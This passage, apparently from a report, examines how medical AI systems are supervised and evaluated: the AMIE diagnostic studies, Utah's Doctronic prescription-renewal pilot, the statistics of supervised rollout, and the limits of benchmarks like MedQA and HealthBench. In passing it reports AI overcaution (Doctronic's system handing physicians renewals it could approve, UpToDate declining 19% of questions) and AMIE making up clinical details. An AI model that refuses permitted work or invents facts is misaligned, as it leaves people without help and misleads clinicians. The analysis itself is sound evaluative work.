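An early step might be to let AI interview patients but not advise them. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using a Gemini 2.0 Flash version of AMIE, Google's conversational system. They call this asynchronous oversight because a physician reviews the case later instead of watching the conversation.

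AMIE asks about symptoms and medical history by text chat. It is not allowed to give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A separate program checks each reply before the patient sees it and tries to rewrite any that contains advice. AMIE then drafts a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up.

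Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, going through each one with AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same ban on advice as AMIE. More experienced physicians reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians graded the results. An AI grader scored the accuracy of the diagnoses.

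| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The rules suited AMIE better than the physicians, who are used to discussing possible diagnoses as they go and had not been trained to hold back. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how these clinicians perform in ordinary practice.

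Reviewing an AMIE case took about 60% as long as physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. If such a consultation takes 20 minutes, the review takes 12, and a physician could handle five patients an hour instead of three. But the two times come from separate studies, and typing is slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary visit may be smaller. The reviewers also found the work demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

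The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. But the edits also improved the follow-up recommendations and corrected details that AMIE had made up. The reviewers had no special training for the task, and the graders may have wanted different things from a note. A very good draft also has more room to get worse than to improve.

Even so, this result complicates the case for widening autonomy in steps, which relies on the reviewing physician as both the safeguard and the source of evidence. If her edits often make good diagnoses worse, her disagreements with the AI are a poor guide to its mistakes.

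### AMIE with real patients

Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, March 2026). This version had more freedom than the one in the earlier study, in that it told patients what their diagnosis might be, as something to discuss with their clinician.

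A physician watched every chat live through a video call with screen sharing. The physician had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- the AI caused the patient significant emotional distress
- the conversation could lead to clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop.

Nobody stopped a chat, but in three cases the supervisor added something during it or at the end. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

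The researchers reviewed 98 patients' records eight weeks after their appointments. The final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list for 56% of them, among the first three for 75%, and among the first seven for 90%. These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because diagnostic tests had confirmed the diagnosis for only 46 patients, and the treating clinicians had received AMIE's list beforehand, which could have influenced their conclusions.

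Physicians who graded the plans without knowing their source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans. But they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could examine patients and read their records, while AMIE had only the chat. AMIE may have been right to consider more diagnoses and suggest more tests because it had less information.

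The study doesn't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency such as a heart attack and send the patient to hospital in time, which is probably the most important thing for a system like this to get right. Clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and no participant went on to need it. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Screening can fail, as it did for two people who started a chat and turned out to have a pregnancy-related or mental health problem that didn't match the reason in their records.

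Live monitoring is hard to sustain because it takes up a physician for the whole chat and the patient still needs an appointment afterwards, so it makes more sense as a temporary stage. The underlying model changed after 50 chats, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, so each model handled only about half of the supervised cases.

### Utah's pilots

Utah has gone further by allowing AI to issue some prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily adjust how a rule applies to one AI product if the agency that regulates the field agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI under such an arrangement to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days.

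The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. It lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a prescription database for anything more recent. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If the software approves the renewal, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Otherwise a physician decides. The software can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, but the list of drugs it can renew has more than 170 entries, from vitamin D to blood thinners and flecainide,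 a drug for abnormal heart rhythms.

The agreement reduces physician review in three stages.

| Stage | Which patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes out |
| Later review | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Monthly checks | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals |

Moving from prior approval to later review crosses the delegation boundary on the autonomy gradient, because the patient can then get the drug before any physician has looked at the case. The agreement lists measures for each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach to advance to the next stage. The office can end the agreement at any time.

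Other accounts of the stages differ. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes prior approval for the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage. If so, physicians would review about 100 of the next 1,000 patients' renewals instead of all of them.

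In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

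It did make some changes, however. The slides for the board list tighter requirements on health records, outside validation of the data and the removal of one drug from the list. This supports working in stages, because officials could fix problems while physicians were still approving each prescription.

About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

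The state later released five months of results. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 renewal recommendations, and reviewers would dispute about 65 of them. A physician can stop those 65 prescriptions if approval is required first, but with later review they would already have gone to the pharmacy.

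Many of these disputes may be minor. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in the cases it had analysed by the three-month report, but those are the company's own ratings.

Nolla Health's October 2026 pilot covers first-time prescriptions for acne, and its supervision also moves from prior approval to later review and then to monthly checks. But a patient renewing a drug has already taken it, and a clinician chose it for them. Software that writes a first prescription has to judge whether the patient has acne and which treatment is suitable. A high agreement rate for Doctronic's renewals is therefore weak evidence that Nolla's software is ready to act alone. Utah has also signed an agreement with Legion Health, which Drug Topics (2026) cites, and in its slides it asks the medical board for help with about 40 more proposals.

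### UpDoc's limits

UpDoc's insulin software already acts alone within limits that a clinician sets, but it didn't earn that freedom in stages.

Widening autonomy in supervised steps is easier to defend for UpDoc than for an LLM. Because UpDoc's dosing logic is deterministic, engineers can test it on a wide range of readings before any patient uses it. An LLM may respond differently to two patients who describe the same problem in different words, so reviewing 250 conversations reveals less about how it will handle the next one.

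A clinician could still widen UpDoc's autonomy gradually for an individual patient by starting with a low maximum dose and raising it if the readings stay safe.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose reviewers find no serious errors in a supervised stage. How low must the true error rate be? If each case independently has a probability *p* of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is

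(1 − *p*)^*n*

Reviewers can rule out a serious error rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence if they find no serious errors in about 3,000 cases. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would fall below 5% at 2,995 cases. If reviewers find one serious error, they need about 4,750 cases in total.

The table gives the highest error rate that would still be compatible with finding no serious errors, using the same 95% standard.

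| Supervised cases | Number | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE's clinic study | 100 | 1 in 34 |
| Doctronic, prior approval | 250 | 1 in 84 |
| Doctronic, prior approval and later review | 1,250 | 1 in 418 |
| Needed to rule out more than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If Doctronic's software made a serious error in 1 in 1,000 renewals, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing none among the first 250 patients, assuming one renewal each. So prior approval on this scale can catch a system that is badly unsafe, but it can't show that serious errors are rare.

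The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. If the software recommends renewal for 72% of the 250 patients, only about 180 cases test whether its approvals are safe. Most of those could be for common drugs such as statins, which would reveal little about flecainide. Dinsmore's version, with 250 renewals for each drug class, would help. Across the roughly nine broad classes on the agreement's list, that would give about 2,250 renewals, but the limit for any single class would still be 1 in 84.

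The monthly checks add cases slowly. If physicians reviewed 5–10% of renewals, they would reach 3,000 reviews only after the system had processed between 30,000 and 60,000 renewals. Pharmacists and patients might report some serious errors sooner, though a patient who becomes ill may not suspect a drug they have taken for years.

This doesn't mean Utah should require 3,000 approvals before it relaxes supervision. One in 1,000 is a judgement about acceptable risk, and the right figure depends on how often doctors make serious errors when they renew the same drugs. Doctronic argues that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Going without a drug can also be dangerous. But a state that relaxes supervision after 250 patients accepts more uncertainty than "no serious incidents" might suggest.

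### Agreement is not correctness

Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study of 500 urgent care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. This is the company's own claim, and its chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also did not test prescription renewal. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of the same cases, so the AI and the clinician often chose the same treatment after reaching different diagnoses, at least one of which may have been wrong.

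The 91% agreement in Utah is more relevant but hard to interpret on its own. If physicians would approve 90% of all renewal requests, software that picked 720 of 1,000 at random would get agreement on about 90% of them, close to Doctronic's rate. To tell whether the software can recognise unsuitable renewals, the state would also need to know how many of the other 280 requests the physicians approved. According to the state's slides, the system has generally been overcautious, which suggests that it left physicians many requests it could have approved.

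Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the software. If a patient says their blood pressure is fine and nobody measures it, the AI and the physician may both renew a prescription when the patient needs a different dose. A comment in Drug Topics notes that Doctronic's system can't take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, but a pharmacist can.

The slides also report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is reassuring if physicians are usually right about renewals. But at least one physician is wrong whenever two disagree about a renewal, and they can also agree on the wrong decision. Checking whether a decision was right requires evidence beyond another opinion, such as a blood test or the patient's health over the following months. AMIE's clinic study came closer to this by reviewing records after eight weeks.

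### Where the five views part

The five views on clinician approval differ partly over values, but also over questions that evidence can help to answer.

- What do benchmarks show? The case for autonomous AI is much weaker if high scores don't carry over to real patients.
- Does AI know its limits? Dividing cases works only if software can tell which ones to hand over. Doctronic's system also relies on this when it decides which renewals to pass to a physician.
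- Do clinicians catch AI errors? If they rarely do, approving every decision protects few patients, and supervised stages produce misleading evidence.
- Do patients benefit? A system could agree with doctors, save them time and still leave patients no healthier.
- Who answers for harm? When autonomy widens in steps, responsibility may have to move as the doctor's role shrinks.

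## What medical question-answering benchmarks measure

The case for autonomous AI depends largely on how well models do in tests. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or cases with a scoring rule. Researchers use them to compare new models with older ones. Two of the best known in medicine are MedQA, a multiple-choice exam, and HealthBench, which scores written answers against checklists.

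### MedQA

MedQA draws on the first two steps of the exam that doctors must pass to practise in the United States, according to *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025). This invented question shows the format.

> A 58-year-old man wakes with severe pain at the base of his big toe. The joint is red and swollen, and fluid from it contains needle-shaped crystals. He started a new drug for high blood pressure a month ago. Which drug most likely contributed to his condition?
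>
> A. Amlodipine
> B. Hydrochlorothiazide
> C. Losartan
> D. Diltiazem

The crystals indicate gout, and hydrochlorothiazide can trigger gout by raising uric acid, so the answer is B. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. With four options, guessing would score about 25%.

The benchmark question includes all the information the model needs, whereas a real patient might say only that his foot hurts. In the question, someone has already asked the patient about new drugs, drawn fluid from the joint and examined it under a microscope.

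In late 2022, Google's Med-PaLM got about two-thirds of MedQA right, enough to pass. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 96% in 2024, leaving little room to improve. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 500 of the questions in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, and GPT-5 scored 96.2%. When they tested newer models in February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.2 scored only 94.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two points on 500 questions is ten answers, so the lower scores probably don't mean that the newer models know less medicine. MedQA has become too easy to rank the leading models reliably.

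### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. OpenAI generated some artificially and got others from people who were trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The model being tested has to write the best possible reply to the last message.

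Each conversation has its own rubric, a marking checklist written by physicians. The 262 physicians who took part had practised in 60 countries, and they wrote 48,562 criteria in all. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, as TechRound explains. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes the scoring rule, which amounts to

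score = points for all criteria met ÷ maximum possible points

Penalties reduce the points a response earns but not the maximum possible score. Suppose a father writes that his three-year-old has had a temperature of 39°C since yesterday but is drinking and playing, and asks how much ibuprofen to give. An invented rubric might look like this.

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
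| Explains that the dose depends on the child's weight | 8 | Yes |
| Lists signs that need urgent care, such as trouble breathing | 9 | No |
| Advises giving plenty to drink | 5 | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes |
| Recommends leftover antibiotics | −6 | Yes |

The maximum is 8 + 9 + 5 + 3 = 25 points. The reply gets 8 + 5 + 3 − 6 = 10, or 40%. Without the advice about antibiotics it would get 64%, even though it would still leave out when the father should take his child to hospital. A benchmark score averages thousands of results like this, so many small successes can obscure a dangerous omission.

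When HealthBench launched, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o 32% and o3 60%, according to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary, *HealthBench*. Longer replies have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI now also reports scores adjusted for length. In June 2026, the best adjusted score on LLM Reference's *HealthBench* page was 57.0, for a preview of GPT-5.6. The preview's unadjusted score was 55.6, lower than o3's a year earlier, perhaps because the newer model writes shorter answers.

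In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench that covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. OpenAI chose 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates, and at least three physicians reviewed each one, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores on the benchmark.

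| Who wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5 after adjustment for length, according to LLM Reference.

The physicians wrote about their own specialties, with unlimited time and access to the web. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, which is a reason for caution. But about a third of the tasks came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, so the choice of tasks probably didn't favour AI. The marking may have favoured AI, because a doctor answering a colleague might write only three sentences, and she would get no credit under a rubric for what she knew but left out.

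### General models against clinical tools

Vishwanath and colleagues, mainly at NYU Langone Health, compared three general-purpose models with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in June 2026.

The comparison's first stage used 500 MedQA questions, the second used 500 HealthBench prompts, and the third used 100 questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private GPT system during their work. Twelve physicians marked the answers in the third stage, three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them. They gave up to four points each for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and from the journal's published *Peer Review File*.

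| | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models led at every stage, but on MedQA Claude answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenEvidence's maker has claimed a perfect score on licensing-exam questions, but in this test the product missed 52 of 500.

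The physicians' marks are more informative. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with ordinary search results, scored 3.27, about the same as the clinical tools. The researchers found no significant difference between systems in harmful content or made-up claims, though 100 questions are too few to reveal rare dangers.

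Part of UpToDate's low score may come from refusing to answer. It declined 19% of the questions, while the general models declined 1–3%. If physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's average on the questions it did answer would be about 3.7, slightly above Gemini's. The researchers later sorted the physicians' written comments on low-scoring answers, excluding refusals, and counted 20 faults for UpToDate, 21 for GPT-5.2, 19 for Claude and 52 for OpenEvidence. Comments were optional, so these counts are rough, but they suggest the two clinical tools have different weaknesses. OpenEvidence's answers were often incomplete or disorganised.

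The questions may also have favoured the general models, because they came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT chatbot. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as drug doses and a general model for second opinions on hard cases. If other doctors do the same, the questions they send to a GPT chatbot are a poor sample of what they ask OpenEvidence.

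### What the reviewers objected to

The first version of the study used no real questions, and no physicians marked the answers. One reviewer thought its flaws were too deep for revision alone to fix. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the newest models might have seen the questions during training. The researchers agreed that this was a serious threat and added the 100 NYU questions, which had never been public. The models ranked in broadly the same order on these questions.

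The format was another problem. The researchers used only HealthBench prompts that needed a single reply, and the reviewer argued that this format suited chatbots better than reference tools. The researchers replied that the NYU questions were closer to the way clinicians look things up. But those questions also tested one reply at a time, so no system had to ask a follow-up question and use the answer.

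The reviewer also thought that two clinical tools and three general models were a fragile basis for conclusions about whole categories. The researchers dropped the combined comparison and reported only differences between individual systems. They said they used few questions because they had to enter each one by hand, as the clinical tools did not let outside software submit questions.

Another weakness is that the general models answered the MedQA and HealthBench questions in February 2026, while the clinical tools' answers dated from September to November 2025. All the systems answered the NYU questions in February 2026, so that stage was fairer.

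After the second round of review, the researchers agreed to treat the physicians' marks as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. That seems right, although physicians marking the same answer agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Most disagreements were by a single point, and each system's average drew on 300 sets of marks, so the averages are much more reliable than any individual mark.

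After publication, OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". According to Spichak, the company said the researchers had wanted access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, stood by the study and its disclosures. The preprint disclosed that he consults for Google, whose Gemini came first in two of the three stages. In a later preprint by other researchers, OpenEvidence beat the general models, but the company had helped develop and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who judged the answers.

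### Do the scores measure clinical ability?

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Position*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should use data to check the construct validity of medical benchmarks instead of assuming it.

Kim and Yoon attempted such a check by comparing models' benchmark scores with 702 results for 85 LLMs from 168 studies of clinical performance. MedQA predicted these results better than any other benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.59 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings). It predicted less well how models communicate with patients, manage their care overall or extract information from records.

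Even the correlation of 0.59 may overstate how well MedQA predicts clinical performance. Most of the "clinical performance" results came from written cases, quizzes and board exams, and two-thirds used multiple-choice questions, so MedQA was largely being compared with other exams. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had a correlation of 0.54 with the same results. Much of what MedQA measures may therefore be a model's general ability, which helps with nearly any written test.

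### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions. A contaminated model might have memorized that the answer to the gout question is hydrochlorothiazide without being able to work it out.

One way to check whether a model has memorized benchmark questions is to test it on new ones of the same type and difficulty. If it scored 95% on the public questions and 88% on the new ones, memory would probably explain much of the gap. The NYU questions can't be used for this check because physicians marked the answers on a different scale. The NYU results make it unlikely that contamination alone put the general models ahead of the clinical tools, but contamination could still have inflated Gemini's 97.4% on MedQA.

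A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* also suspected that OpenAI had used private knowledge of HealthBench while developing its later models. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini by almost 9 points on HealthBench but trailed it at the other two stages. This would fit the reviewer's suspicion, but GPT-5.2 might simply be better at the kind of conversation in HealthBench.

Newer models don't solve the problem and may make it worse, because old questions have had more time to enter their training data.

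### Changing the answer options

Suppose someone replaced hydrochlorothiazide in the gout question with "none of the other answers". A model could still answer correctly by working out how the other three drugs affect uric acid and ruling them out. But if it had only learned to associate gout with hydrochlorothiazide, it might choose another blood-pressure drug.

Bedi and colleagues made this change to MedQA questions in a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*. The models lost accuracy, and those designed to reason before answering lost the least. This is some evidence that models rely on familiar patterns, but the altered questions may also be harder for people, because they have to confidently reject every other option. The best comparison would be with doctors who took both versions. The smaller losses among reasoning models suggest that the gap has narrowed, though the models tested are now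 old.

Shortcuts also affect questions with images. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), clinicians rated how much reasoning and visual skill various benchmarks require, and the ratings varied widely. Models can answer questions from one benchmark, based on the journal *JAMA*, using the text alone, so a high score on it is poor evidence that a model can read a scan.

### Patients the tests leave out

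A model could do well on every question in a benchmark and still be untested on most of the work it will do. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined 18,707 questions from six benchmarks, all of the kind the public asks. They used GPT-5.2 to sort the questions by topic, patient and purpose. Two physicians checked a sample of 80 and found the labels reasonable 97% of the time.

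Of the questions, 5.5% were about managing a chronic disease, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Preventive care made up 2.7% of the questions and 23% of visits. Only 4.6% of the questions mentioned a patient over 65, and 6.4% concerned children. Only 0.6% of the questions included text copied directly from medical records.

The mix of questions affects a model's overall score because it sets the weight of each topic in the average. Suppose a model gets 70% of chronic-disease questions right and 95% of the rest. It scores 93.6% if 5.5% of the questions concern chronic disease and 85.3% if 39% do, although its ability hasn't changed.

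A fair benchmark for chatbots needn't match the mix of appointments at a clinic, because people may ask a chatbot about a rash and see a doctor about their diabetes. The age figures are uncertain, since a 70-year-old who asks about ibuprofen without giving her age would probably count as an ordinary adult.

The shortage of questions about suicide is harder to excuse. Only 73 of the 18,707 questions mentioned suicidal thoughts, and 9 of those came from the newest group of benchmarks, which includes HealthBench. A model could handle all nine well and still fail often with real people in crisis.

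Rajkomar and colleagues, who work at Apple, claim only that the benchmarks provide little evidence about how models perform on the missing topics, not that models do worse on them. Filling this gap requires a better test rather than a better model. HealthBench Professional adds harder tasks from clinicians' work, but it doesn't fill the gap for questions from the public.

### Real clinical text

BRIDGE, a benchmark from researchers at Mass General Brigham, uses text from electronic health records, case reports and patient consultations. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, the team tested 95 LLMs on 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks include triage, diagnosis, extracting information from notes and assigning billing codes.

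Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that the best model scored 44.8%, although top models have scored about 92 on medical exams. Clinical notes are much messier than exam questions. A note might read "pt c/o SOB, hx CHF, ?PE", meaning the patient is short of breath, has a history of heart failure and may have a clot in the lungs. A program has to recognise that the clot is only suspected.

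But choosing one of four options is easier than finding every drug in a long note or picking one billing code from thousands, even when the text is equally clear. The drop from 92 to 44.8 therefore doesn't mean that models lose half their medical ability when given a real record. A doctor's score on the same tasks would help to show how much of the difficulty lies in the tasks themselves.

The published results date from June 2026, and newer models may do better. The team's public leaderboard, which had grown to 107 models by that month, should show whether the gap closes.

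### AI as the examiner

HealthBench uses an AI grader because physicians would take a very long time to mark thousands of written answers against 48,562 criteria. OpenAI found that the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That level of agreement is a reasonable standard for a single criterion, such as whether a reply mentions a child's weight. It is less reassuring if the grader's mistakes are all in the same direction, for example favouring answers written in a style like its own.

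The *Nature Medicine* researchers first used GPT-4.1 alone to mark HealthBench responses. After reviewers complained that an OpenAI model was marking OpenAI's test, they switched to a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This meant that no single company controlled the marking, but the study was also testing all three models.

OpenEvidence's HealthBench score fell from 74.3 in the preprint to 62.6 in the published study, and UpToDate's fell from 75.2 to 61.3, even though the researchers appear to have reused the answers. The published study used new judges, but other changes in the scoring may also have contributed. If the new judges caused most of the fall, changing judges shifted these scores by more than the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini.

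Newer models may be better graders, and adjusting for length removes one known bias. But neither change makes the graders independent, so physicians still need to grade a sample of answers without knowing who wrote them, as they did with the NYU questions.

### Choosing candidates, not approving them

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should be used to identify promising models and never to justify putting one into use. They point out that many models with top scores have failed at related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have helped patients. The version of the abstract with the authors' names says that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot" establish readiness for deployment, but another version, also titled *Position*, says only that they "often tell us very little about deployment readiness".

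The stronger claim is convincing for systems like those in the *Nature Medicine* study. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) explains why a better test might not be enough. Anyone who relies on a score makes assumptions about the task, such as that patients will describe their symptoms as clearly as the test does, and about outcomes, such as that high-scoring answers lead to better health. The full paper, *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), argues that even the best-designed benchmark cannot settle some of these assumptions. Studies with human users can test the assumptions about the task, but testing those about outcomes requires following patients to see whether they get better.

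The ICML argument has some tension, though, because if models with modest scores have helped patients, a hospital that considers only the top scorers may reject a useful one. Benchmarks are safer for eliminating models that fail at something essential to the job than for choosing between two that both do well. For example, a model that can't tell a suspected clot from a confirmed one shouldn't summarise hospital notes, even if it scores well on MedQA.

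Benchmarks are still worth running because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them. Running 500 MedQA questions through GPT-5.2 would cost about $7 at the early 2026 price in the *Peer Review File*, assuming 300 tokens (pieces of words) per question and 1,000 per answer. The physicians' stage needed 12 doctors to make 1,800 assessments. Low costs let outsiders check a company's claims, as the NYU team did with OpenEvidence's perfect exam score.

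Benchmarks also make it practical to retest a product whenever the maker replaces the underlying model. A hospital could spot a sharp fall in the score before any patient used the new version, though a good score wouldn't prove that the new version was safe for patients.

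## Whether benchmark scores carry over to patients

A model can do well on a benchmark and badly with patients for three main reasons. The patients may differ from those it was developed or tested on. The information the model receives may be less complete than a test question, or worded differently. The person using the model may misread its answer or steer it towards a wrong one. These problems often occur together, but a clinician who checks the output can fix some much better than others.

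### Different patients: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt antibiotics can save the patient. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed Epic's sepsis model, a risk score that updated every 15 minutes. Epic's own figures implied that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without sepsis 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

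Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model scored the sepsis stay higher 63% of the time. At the alert threshold they examined, it flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. Doctors had given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 sepsis cases it flagged, so the model flagged about 38 stays for each one in which they had not.

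Differences between patients were probably only part of the explanation. Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, and the model's inputs included orders for antibiotics, which show that a doctor already suspects an infection. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to local patients first. According to the health news site STAT, Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The company adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

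### Members of the public with a chatbot

Unlike the sepsis model, which took its inputs straight from the hospital record, a chatbot depends on what someone types. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much that matters. Between August and October 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

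Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. They included irrelevant details about diet and daily life, so participants had to work out which details mattered. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each group produced 600 responses.

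The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly, without a participant.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant, named a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Alone, chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models did much worse than the models alone. Fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the participants using the models named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

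On average, the three models named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases when they read the full scenario, and in about 69 when they relied on what a participant told them. Participants named one in their final answers in at most about 34 cases. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points when the models had to rely on participants, and by at least another 35 or so between the models' responses and the participants' final answers.

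The scoring may exaggerate the total loss. An answer counted as correct if it named any relevant condition. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. But this can't explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group, since the same rule applied to both groups.

### What the transcripts showed

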